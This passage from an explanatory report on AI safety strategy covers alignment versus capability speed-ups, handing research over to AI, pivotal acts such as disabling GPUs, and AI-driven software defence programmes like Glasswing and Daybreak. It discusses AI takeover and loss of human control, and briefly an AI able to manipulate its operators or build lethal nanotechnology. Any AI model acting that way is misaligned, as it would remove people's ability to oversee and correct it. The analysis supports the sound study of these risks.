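If AI speeds up alignment work *s* times and capability work *c* times, the window shrinks to 12/*c* months. In each of those months the researchers do *s* months' worth of alignment work, so they do 12 × *s*/*c* months' worth. They need 24, so *s*/*c* must be at least 2.

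| Alignment speed-up (*s*) | Capability speed-up (*c*) | Window, in months | Alignment work done, in months at human pace | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 | No |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 16 | No |
| 4 | 1 | 12 | 48 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.5 | 24 | 24 | Just |

Whether alignment research finishes in time depends on its speed relative to capability research, so a fourfold speed-up fails in one case and succeeds by a wide margin in another. If AI made both kinds of research ten times faster, the researchers would still do only 12 months' worth of alignment work, in about five weeks. In the last row, AI does not help at all, and the work gets finished because developers halve the pace of capability progress.

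Work that only humans can do makes the problem harder. Suppose that six of the 24 months are spent checking results and making decisions that nobody is willing to leave to an AI. If capability research goes three times faster, the window lasts four months, so the humans run out of time even if AI does everything else instantly.

There is reason to expect *s* and *c* to rise together, since both kinds of research involve writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Leike acknowledged in 2022 that an AI very similar to his proposed alignment researcher might accelerate AI in general more than alignment, but replied that the automation of AI research was probably coming anyway (condition 1). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same observation about OpenAI's current plan in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind* (2026), where he describes recursive self-improvement and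 the automated alignment researcher as "very similar points on the tech tree". He would rather developers made AI worse at improving itself and better at mathematics or medicine. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has chosen not to focus specially on mathematics because it considers self-improvement and automated alignment research more urgent.

Capability research may even have an advantage, because its results are often easier to score. Pachocki notes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others. Carlsmith takes some comfort that problems with judging AI's work will also slow the automation of capability research, but he thinks parts of alignment research are unusually hard to judge. He would therefore first automate the research that experiments or formal proofs can check, then use the resulting AI researchers to find better ways of judging the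 conceptual work.

Developers can also change the ratio by giving alignment more of their computing power, as OpenAI promised to do in 2023, or by holding capability research back. OpenAI has the most explicit plan to rely on this ratio, but its published measures do not give a value for either *s* or *c*, so outsiders cannot calculate the company's ratio.

### Whether to hand over

The plan becomes fastest at the handover, when people stop checking each step. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for something more complete, the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring that the research is safe or good. He does not think his plan requires a hand-off. After a handover that stops short of one, humans could still review the work as it continues and step in only when they found a problem.

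EconoTimes reports that Altman said in an interview published on 18 November 2026 that he and Brockman, his fellow leader at OpenAI, agreed that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", though they differed over the risks and how to prevent it. He said that people in Silicon Valley increasingly contemplate or advocate such a transfer. Business Today adds that both men strongly oppose a gradual transfer, and that Altman worries about accidental transfers as well as deliberate ones.

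This is quite different from what Altman said in February, when he laid out a plan to eventually hand the leadership of OpenAI to an AI. Agarwal (2026) describes the plan in *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI*. If an AI ran the company that was building superintelligence, it might soon control humanity's future as well.

OpenAI's statement of 30 November also changes the "repeat" step. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman and Brockman argue that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it became much smarter than people. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers could relax these limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. On this view, solving alignment would not be enough to justify building the next system. OpenAI mentioned no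 such limit in 2023, when it planned to use its automated researcher to "iteratively align superintelligence".

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI has not proposed where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obey it, or what would happen if one did not. Opposition to handing over control also does not settle how much of the AI's research people will check. Pachocki lists "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop" among OpenAI's priorities, so the company does not claim to have found them yet.

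OpenAI's agents already run for more than three hours for every hour a human researcher works. If that ratio reached 100 to 1, a researcher who did nothing but read would have less than five minutes to review each eight-hour day of agent work. People would have to check small samples or rely on other AI systems to choose what to review.

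## Using a lead to end the period of danger

Suppose alignment research succeeds, and one developer has a powerful AI that reliably does what its operators intend. A few months later, another developer may have one that doesn't, and safety techniques don't protect people from a company that ignores them. Yudkowsky and MIRI concluded that somebody would have to use the first safe system to stop the unsafe ones. They use the term "acute risk period" for the time during which some actor could cause a global catastrophe by deploying unsafe powerful AI. A "pivotal act" ends this period by stopping others from deploying catastrophic AI.

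### Why one safe system might not be enough

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so too. If those five gained the ability at even intervals, the first would have it after about five months. The chips that run AI are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so weaker and weaker actors gain the ability over time. He thinks that if the big developers all held back, that would only delay the danger, unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

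A careful developer also cannot settle for a weak system. Yudkowsky writes that a sponge is very safe, but that building one does not stop a careless rival (his example is Facebook's AI laboratory) from destroying the world six months later. The first safe system therefore has to be strong enough to stop such rivals. A system that strong could also kill everyone if its design failed, and he compares it to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only because its builders made it so.

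Yudkowsky also denies that there are any "pivotal weak acts", which an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out. He argues that people's current abilities aren't enough to stop all the other developers, who would resist and are about equally capable. So whoever wants to stop them needs an AI that can find solutions humans could not have found.

That argument leaves out two things besides ideas that people may lack, which are labour and authority. A million copies of an AI no cleverer than a good engineer could do work that no company could afford to pay people for. A government has the authority to order a data centre to close, while a private company could close it only by attacking it. Yudkowsky's answer is that governments would have to do this everywhere, and he did not expect them to, so his claim that no weak act exists is partly a forecast about politics.

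### MIRI's backward reasoning

MIRI (2017) had reached a similar conclusion in the strategy section of a fundraising appeal. It reasoned backward from a future that had gone well to what had most likely come before. MIRI argued that people would need a long stable period to work out what a good future is, that they could not have one until the acute risk period ended, and that ending it would take some new technology. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could do this, so it pictured an AI carrying out a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks, just enough to end the danger.

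Some readers mistook this for MIRI's own plan. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explained that the list described what MIRI would be "least surprised to see" if things went well, and that MIRI was not trying to develop AGI. Its research concerned the earliest step, finding kinds of AI that would be easier to understand and align.

The correction matters for any developer that wants to use the argument, because MIRI asked which path would most likely have led to a good outcome, and even that path may usually end in disaster. A developer deciding whether to build needs to know how often the path succeeds for those who take it, and MIRI didn't estimate that.

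### "Minimal" aligned AI

MIRI wanted the first such system to be a "minimal aligned AGI", with only the capabilities it needs to end the acute risk period, because it expected alignment to be very hard and each added capability to make it harder. "Minimal" refers to the system's capabilities. MIRI wanted developers to over-engineer the system for safety, though some readers misread the phrase as "minimally aligned", as if developers should do the least safety work they could get away with.

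Yudkowsky proposed choosing the AI's task by a principle of minimality, under which the best task is the one that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, even if another looks milder to the public. Persuading every government to ban dangerous research would injure no one and destroy nothing, but the AI would have to model human minds well enough to sway presidents and generals, and an AI that can do that can also manipulate its operators. Designing a frightening machine could be safer by this principle, because the AI might need to understand only physics and engineering.

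The principle also applies inside the system. Searching every field for a solution is more dangerous than searching within one, because the AI may come up with plans that nobody has thought to forbid. The designers would therefore limit routine work to a single field and make the AI ask permission for wider searches. The operators would check the results of those searches before using them.

### What counts as pivotal

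The original definition of a pivotal act covered more than stopping rival developers. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the alignment material, defines them as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Making some people far more intelligent than anyone alive today could count, but curing cancer would not, because it would leave the alignment problem unchanged.

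Arbital explains the difference with a deck of cards. Most cards are ordinary AI systems, a red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well, and a black ace is one that destroys everything. Someone keeps dealing until an ace appears. An act that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal. One that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is "highly desirable, but not pivotal", and slowing the deal by 1% changes nothing important.

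Arbital keeps the definition this strict because researchers are tempted to stretch it to cover whatever they already work on. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* objects that people had begun to use the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A reply to that post says a delay can qualify if somebody has a plan for using the time. For example, a six-year delay is enough if a second project would make the world safe by the end of it.

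Destroying every advanced chip would stop AI development only until the factories made more. The developer would also need a way to keep the factories closed, or something already under way that would make AI safe before they reopened.

### The examples and what they assume

**Disabling the world's AI chips.** Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act, and the best known, is "burn all GPUs" (graphics processing units, the chips on which developers train most AI). He says he does not advocate it and would not choose it, because tiny machines would have to hunt down chips all over a complicated world. He uses it as a mild overestimate of how powerful an AI would have to be to stop everyone else. He writes that all the pivotal acts he knows of are too far outside acceptable politics to discuss, so outsiders cannot check whether the ones he prefers would take less power or do less harm.

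**Fast human brain emulation.** In Arbital's example, operators tell an AI to build a device that scans human brains and runs them as software. They scan fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, so a century of thinking takes less than four days. The emulated researchers would still have to solve alignment, and they might fail, but they would no longer have to hurry. The example assumes that an AI can work out how to emulate a brain without modelling human minds in much detail, which would be one of the dangerous kinds of thinking. It also assumes that the fifty researchers remain sane and trustworthy after centuries of subjective time.

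**Advanced nanotechnology.** An AI that could build machines from molecules might let its operators do something else on Arbital's list, such as emulating brains or stopping hostile superintelligences from arising. The AI would have to get most of the design right without long trial and error, because a million failed attempts would be impractical. It would also have to stay aligned while doing work very unlike its training. A developer that took this route would be deliberately giving its AI the tools it most feared other AIs would have. Yudkowsky uses the same technology to illustrate how an unaligned AI could kill everyone, by getting a human to mix mail-order proteins that assemble into the first tiny factory.

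Yudkowsky also describes a task in which an AI must put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cellular level but not the molecular level, and then do nothing else. The AI would have to invent new technology to do this, and its developer would have to direct it at exactly this goal and get it to stop without harmful side effects. The task itself would not protect anyone, but a developer that could do all three would have roughly the capability and control that a pivotal act needs. Some alignment researchers doubt that the task is as simple as it sounds, because "without harmful side effects" implicitly covers much of what people care about. Yudkowsky thinks that teaching an AI all of human values would be far harder.

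In all four cases the AI must invent something humans don't know how to make, and the operators must rely on it before they fully understand it. Any developer with such an AI would have met the most demanding form of condition 3.

### Who would be fit to try

MIRI called a project "operationally adequate" if it had:

- strong operational security, so that nobody could steal the system;
- research closure, meaning that it could keep dangerous findings to itself;
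- trustworthy command, which MIRI staff later explained as leaders who all understand the danger and will let the technical staff delete the system;
- a commitment to the common good, including the humility not to impose its own idea of a perfect future;
- a "security mindset", which demands reasons to believe that a design is safe and not just an absence of known flaws;
- enough money, people and computing power;
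- a heavy emphasis on alignment work.

The project would also need a lead long enough to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI said in 2017 that no existing project met all these conditions, though it could see ways for one to meet them.

Developers also had to be able to explain which problems each part of the system was solving and why the parts were safe together. Modern AI, which developers grow more than they design, is far from meeting this requirement. MIRI expected that developers who chose the wrong kind of AI could not align it afterwards without delays of several years. Yudkowsky estimates that the first rival would arrive after about five months, so a developer that discovered late that its approach was hard to align would need several times that lead.

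The more of its research a project keeps secret, the harder it is for outsiders to tell whether its leaders are trustworthy and whether its commitment to the common good is real.

### Critch's objection to the intention

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argues that a plan to shut down other AI projects by force does harm long before anybody can carry it out. The plans he discusses include hacking into the projects' computers, destroying their hardware with tiny robots, running mass media campaigns to get them shut down legally, and threatening to do any of this.

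A company with such a plan must hire people who are willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other institutions will not want to work with them. As the company grows, its staff will also come to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. When people leave, rivals learn that the company may one day attack them, so those rivals hurry to get powerful AI first and take more risks. If the company gets a powerful system, its staff will feel pressure to use it quickly, before anybody can stop them.

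Critch accepts that unsafe AI could cause human extinction, and that somebody will probably build it if the world lets other projects continue. But he doesn't think it follows that the first developer must stop those projects itself. Before it has a world-changing AI, the developer will probably have weaker ones that are still surprising, and it can show these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders can then help regulate AI. Critch even thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, but he objects to AI developers planning to build them.

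The best reply from Critch's opponents is that he assumes outsiders will listen. As one commenter put it, "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. People who favour pivotal acts generally do so because they expect institutions such as the United Nations to do too little, and they would prefer regulation if they thought it likely. Amodei's call for a slowdown after the Hugging Face attack, and the bill from Casar and Sanders, give Critch some support, but a bill falls far short of a rule that binds every developer in the world.

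The two sides could both be right. The harms Critch describes come from intending to carry out the act, and may arise even if the act would have worked. Pessimists about governments can accept that all these harms are real and still think the alternative is extinction. But they would have to count the extra racing as a drawback of their plan, and it shrinks the lead that the plan needs.

### Many institutions instead of one

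In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, also from 2022, Critch distinguishes an outcome from the process that produces it. His example of an outcome is an "AI immune system", in which the internet is much more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. Building this would be a pivotal act if one developer did it alone, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, installed and governed different parts. Critch does not claim that humanity will manage such a process, but he thinks it is safer than an act because it does not change the whole world at once, and easier because nobody fears that one company is about to make such a change.

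Yudkowsky replied that the example hides the coercion involved. Somebody has to run the emitters, monitor every computer in the world, and deal with countries that refuse. He asked what violence Critch had in mind for those countries, and said that he himself talked of burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such things are.

The reply shows that spreading the work among many institutions would still involve force, but it would change who authorises that force, which was Critch's main point. A treaty among governments has a claim to obedience that a company's secret project lacks. A commenter with experience of building secure systems pointed out a practical problem with the example: nobody has said how to identify a rogue AI. Even if nobody hacked the network, it could fail by missing one. It might also find one in China or Russia, where a strike could be as dangerous as missing it.

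Others defended keeping pivotal acts as an option. One commenter feared that every extra committee would slow down the most careful project while careless ones caught up. The same commenter distinguished between lowering the chance of causing harm and lowering the chance that harm occurs. When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they prevented some harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did more harm. By the same logic, a careful developer that refuses to act may avoid causing harm itself but leave the world in more danger.

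### Whether danger can fade without a decisive act

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, called the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided" in a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky. He thinks aligned AI systems can reduce the danger gradually by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating convincingly how unaligned AI goes wrong, and using up the "free energy" in the world, the easy opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. This approach also includes protective uses of AI that leave everyone else free to build AI.

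A critic of the term pivotal act made a related point in the discussion of *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe by adding layers of protection, so that a failure in one place does not spread, rather than by one heroic intervention. The critic argued that searching for a single act may lead people to overlook changes that would together be enough. A defender answered that people can learn little about AI from general lessons about complex systems, because AI is new, and that vague plans feel hopeful mainly because nobody has worked through the details.

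Some invented figures illustrate the disagreement. If the chance of catastrophe is 8% this year and halves every year, the total risk never exceeds 16%, even if nobody does anything decisive. If safety work instead lowers the yearly chance to 2% and it stays there, the total risk over fifty years is about 64%. So gradual measures can end the acute risk period if they keep reducing the yearly risk, but not if they only hold it at a low level.

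Yudkowsky expects the risk to rise as more actors become able to build dangerous AI. Christiano expects earlier AI systems to raise the level of capability at which an unaligned AI becomes fatal. But he thinks this only postpones the need for a real solution to alignment, and he agrees with Yudkowsky that developers must get the first critical system right. The two disagree about how much developers can learn before then.

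### Rule by force

The most common moral objection to pivotal acts is that they amount to seizing power. An AI that can stop every other developer looks a lot like a weapon, and nobody elected the people who would hold it. They would also be risking everyone's lives. Yudkowsky writes that he would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thinks the alternative is near-certain death for everyone. People who put the danger of that alternative at 5% would be right to refuse such a risk, but his plan doesn't require their consent.

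Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that some pivotal acts need not coerce anyone. He usually has in mind using aligned AI to create fast human brain emulations, who then work out how to build an AI that pursues what humanity would want on reflection. If the developer has a long enough lead and works fast enough, that AI might persuade the world to step back from danger without deceiving or manipulating anyone. Bensinger admits this is a lot to ask. If another developer were about to release a catastrophic system, someone would still have to stop it.

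This version avoids force but requires more time. A developer with a short lead would have to either give up or coerce its rivals. Even with plenty of time and no coercion, a few people would decide what kind of mind should advise humanity.

Bensinger no longer thinks that AI-enabled pivotal acts are the best path, because he doubts that researchers can align the AI. He now favors international agreements that ban the dangerous technology. MIRI, which developed the idea of the pivotal act, shares this position and does not recommend that today's developers attempt one.

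### The entente of democracies

Some safety researchers think that AI about as clever as humans, combined with the United States government's authority, would be enough to keep others from building anything much smarter. Others doubt that the government could enforce a worldwide ban within the next few years.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed a more ambitious role for governments, which he called an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only temporarily, by securing its supply chains, scaling up quickly and keeping advanced chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until even its opponents found it better to join than to compete.

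This strategy resembles a pivotal act because it uses a temporary lead to secure a lasting change. But it mainly addresses the danger of domination by authoritarian states, and would do little about a careless company inside the coalition. Military superiority also wouldn't stop anyone from deploying unsafe AI unless the coalition were willing to use it for that purpose. The acute risk period could therefore continue even after the entente had prevailed over those states.

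The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from technology, replied the same month that this was a suicide race. He argued that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but both sides lose if either builds AI that nobody knows how to control. Tegmark thought developers were closer to building AGI than to controlling it, so scaling up quickly would use up the time they needed for safety. He wanted the United States and China, each out of self-interest, to forbid their own companies to build uncontrollable AI and then press other countries to do the same. Meanwhile, both could compete to build "tool AI" that people can control.

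His argument is strong if condition 3 fails. If a few more years of work would make powerful AI safe, a coalition with a secure lead could take that time, while one in a close race could not. In that case, the entente makes sense only if its members slow down once they are ahead.

Amodei's later essays moved in that direction. In 2024 he had presented a lead as a way to win the contest, but he later valued it largely because it would allow more caution. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, he still wanted to deny chips to autocracies, but he described the resulting advantage as a buffer that would let democracies build powerful AI more carefully. He also set limits on what democracies should do with it, and rejected mass surveillance and propaganda against their own people. That autumn he went further and called for an industry-wide slowdown.

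### Deterrence by sabotage

An entente also has to withstand what its rivals do while it pulls ahead. In the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would not wait for another state to gain superintelligence. They would have a reason to sabotage its project, because they would face domination if that state kept control of the superintelligence and catastrophe if it lost control. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then physically attack data centres if those failed.

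The three authors call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes relations between the great powers, and want states to make the threat clear enough that nobody tries to gain dominance. This is Critch's fear argument applied to governments, which have far better means of acting on that fear than companies do.

Deterrence depends on detecting a rival's bid for dominance in time. States can easily find a huge data centre but not a better algorithm, and a state that misjudges how close its rival is may attack too early or too late. Governments also disagree about what counts as such a bid, and any attack on a data centre could start a war. If deterrence works, it stops any one state from winning, but it doesn't make anyone's AI safe. It prolongs the acute risk period and gives researchers more time during it.

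### The capability, lead and authority each version needs

| Version | What the AI must be able to do | Lead needed | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling AI chips | Invent and direct machines that find chips worldwide | Enough to align the AI and act before the next developer does, with a plan for the time gained | None exists for a company; acting alone would break the law almost everywhere |
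| Fast brain emulation | Work out how to scan and run human brains accurately | Enough to build the scanners and let the emulated researchers finish | Consent of the people scanned; power to stop others if time runs out |
| Advanced nanotechnology | Design new molecular machines with very few trials | Enough to design, build and use them | Depends on the use the operators make of it |
| Pivotal process | Help with security and detection; no single AI need do it all | None for any one developer, but the process must finish before someone deploys catastrophic AI | Agreement of many states, and some way to deal with those that refuse |
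| Entente | Give a coalition military superiority and benefits worth sharing | A clear advantage over authoritarian states, even if temporary | Allied governments, answerable to their voters |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Nothing; existing espionage and weapons may do | None, but each state must detect a rival's bid in time | A government's decision to attack another country's property |

A company could in principle develop the capability and gain the lead on its own, but most of the authority would have to come from governments. If its own government grants that authority, rival states will see the project as a national bid for dominance and will have the reasons for sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe.

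## Spreading defences before dangerous AI is widely available

A developer with a lead could also use it to protect people without stopping anyone else from building AI. Suppose its newest model is the first that can find serious flaws in almost any software. The developer keeps the model from the public but gives it to the people who maintain important software, so that they can fix the flaws before criminals or careless rivals get a model as capable. Unlike a pivotal act, this plan requires no power over other developers, but it does depend on thousands of outside organisations patching their software before the developer loses its lead.

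### Giving defenders a head start

*Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) compares AI development to a race in which every player wants to be ahead, but moving too fast can cause a disaster and moving too slowly may only let a less cautious player go first. Karnofsky, who helped run a large grant-making foundation at the time and later joined Anthropic, proposes "defensive deployment", in which developers would hold AI systems back until they were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, then urgently deploy them to protect the world from systems built by less careful people. He also proposes alignment research and worldwide monitoring of dangerous projects, and does not expect defensive deployment to be enough alone.

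Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, argued in 2023 for a broader policy called "defensive acceleration". He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as secure software, air filtering and early detection of disease. He also wants defences that leave no central authority in charge. A programme in which one AI company decides who counts as a defender fits less well with this second aim than with the first.

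Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, sorts the protective uses of AI into three groups in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). Some help people anticipate problems and plan for them, some help groups with different interests coordinate, and some address particular risks. Repairing software and countering pathogens would belong to the last group.

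These uses can help in time only if the developer reaches the dangerous capability first and notices that it has. It then has to keep thieves from copying the model and give access only to people who will not misuse it. The model must also be safe enough to work on the world's most important systems, which is condition 3 again.

### Finding and fixing software flaws

To defend software, an AI has to read large amounts of code, find the flaws that matter and write fixes that don't break anything else. Someone then has to confirm that each flaw is real. The software's maintainers have to accept and release the fix, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. So the plan needs help from software companies, volunteer programmers, hosting firms, governments and the owners of millions of computers.

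Spreading defences is the only protective use that AI developers have tried on a large scale. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic said that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

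About 50 organisations had access at first. In June Anthropic added about 150 more, in over 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and hoped to give defenders a permanent advantage. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools. Its 200 or so partners were a small fraction of that number, though many of them maintain widely used software.

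Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws of all kinds, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed in total.

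More is known about open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for this work. On 2 November they stood as follows:

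| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by its models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside review, so some of those may be mistaken. The number of patches overstates how much safer the world has become, because a patch protects only the computers whose owners install it.

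*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is harsher. It uses Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, which lists fewer fixes than the running totals. In November the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, only 15 more than in September, while the number of candidates had grown by nearly 12,000. It also marked 1,654 findings as duplicates, and VulnCheck warns that the longer findings wait, the more likely someone else is to find them.

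Dividing 217 by 37,966 is an unfair measure of the project because the larger figure includes flaws that maintainers haven't been told about and so can't fix. Many of the reports may also be too new for a fix. The ledger had 2,096 reported flaws in early September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*) and 4,866 two months later (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Even so, with a 12% repair rate seven months after launch, the world's software is still far from hardened.

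VulnCheck's most awkward evidence is that maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 Anthropic reports they had published. They confirmed six as low-severity flaws and were still assessing nine. Anthropic now offers a scanner that leaves maintainers to check the results, which clears Anthropic's backlog but gives more work to maintainers who already have too much.

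VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that it could credit to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the worst flaws in time, or if attackers still had plenty of older flaws to use.

How quickly a flaw gets fixed seems to depend heavily on who owns the code. Businesses used a scanning tool sold by Anthropic to patch over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. AI can also write many of the patches, but a maintainer still has to decide whether to trust them.

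### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI has chosen to give many more defenders access. In *Daybreak* (2026), published on 22 June, the company said that "frontier defensive capabilities should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". It had arranged access for governments including those of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and security companies could build its models into their services. More than 30 open-source projects had joined a related initiative, Patch the Planet, in which OpenAI pays security experts to check AI findings before a maintainer sees them.

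That initiative addresses the shortage of people that slowed Anthropic's work. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard on widely used open-source projects. The research found that in 94% of the projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. In the initiative's first five days, its experts found hundreds of issues to review, and maintainers accepted dozens of patches.

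OpenAI reports many more repairs than Anthropic. Between March and June, its security tool scanned more than 30,000 collections of code. Human reviewers marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and automatic checks classed over 500,000 as fixed. Nobody outside the company has confirmed these numbers, and they count any finding in a customer's code, however minor, so they do not show that Daybreak protects people better than Glasswing.

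In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders its general models with fewer safeguards, while Daybreak Red gives them models trained specifically for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the specialised model carried out 95% of a set of advanced security requests, compared with 2% for the general model under Blue access. OpenAI controls access by checking identities, monitoring use and requiring legal promises. Its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that customers of its partner firms get the results of the work but not the models. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access, aimed at organisations that protect essential services with few security resources, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*.

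Giving more defenders access to the model lets them fix more software, but it also raises the risk that one of them misuses it or has an account stolen. Anthropic gave fewer people access, accepting slower repairs so that it had fewer users to monitor. OpenAI chose to give more people access so that repairs would go faster. Neither company has published enough about misuse by approved users for outsiders to say which choice was right.

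### The PHP repair

In October 2026, defenders had to repair PHP, a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, had known about an underlying weakness since 2024 but had not found a way to exploit it or a practical fix. At the Foundation's request, the security firm Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July. On 11 August, a Calif researcher showed that the weakness was dangerous, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports. Another firm, Wiz, independently found and reported both critical flaws that the maintainers later fixed.

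The repair took until 21 October because it required major changes to PHP itself. PHP's maintainers wrote it, while companies such as Cloudflare prepared protections that could work before websites updated. American and foreign government agencies joined the effort. The maintainers had to publish it a day early because word had leaked. MeriTalk reports that attack code was already circulating by then, so website owners had to update quickly.

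Many site operators could not update immediately, and some took their sites offline. The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026) reports disruption to government services and websites in the United Kingdom, Finland and Japan. Older versions of PHP will get no official fix.

OpenAI calls the case an example of a "Defender's Window", the short time in which defenders can use frontier models before attackers have similar ones. It is a good example, because AI found the danger and people then repaired software that most of the web depends on. Tom's Hardware objects that if nobody could exploit the weakness without AI, it was harmless until AI researchers worked out how. Whether the researchers gave everyone else a warning or created an emergency depends on condition 1, which here means whether criminals would soon have had a model able to find the same weakness.

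Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes a standard procedure that OpenAI has since proposed for such cases. Maintainers and researchers would first confirm the flaw and test a fix. They would then tell organisations that can protect many others, followed by governments and a wider group of operators, and would keep helping after publication. Telling each new group strengthens the defence but also makes a leak more likely.

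### How many systems would get the fix in time?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimates that the leading Chinese open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. An open-weight model's trained parameters are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it or remove its safeguards. Its developer cannot monitor those users or take the model back. The gap roughly measures how long defenders have before anyone can use a model as capable as their current one.

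Suppose that frontier AI finds a flaw today and an open-weight model that can find it arrives four or seven months later. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to figures from the credit-rating agency Moody's. Suppose this means that owners patch half of the vulnerable systems in three months, half of the remainder in the next three, and so on. After *t* months they have patched a share of 1 − (1/2)^(*t*/3). The table compares this rate with a faster one, and with a case in which the fix takes two months to write, roughly as it did for PHP.

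| Assumption | Patched after 4 months | Patched after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the remaining systems every 60 days; fix ready at once | 75% | 91% |
| Half of the remaining systems every 3 months; fix ready at once | 60% | 80% |
| Half of the remaining systems every 3 months; fix takes 2 months to write | 37% | 69% |

In the slowest case, nearly a third of systems are still open to attack after seven months, or about 315,000 of every million computers with the flaw. An attacker may need only one, if it belongs to a hospital or a power company.

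The smooth curve also assumes that owners never stop patching, but some systems run software that nobody supports any more, and some owners do not know what they are running. SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows* reports that, in any month, close to 40% of organisations in Moody's data had a flaw that attackers were known to exploit and had been open for over 45 days. However, the owners of vital systems may patch sooner than average, and filters like Cloudflare's can protect a website that has not yet updated.

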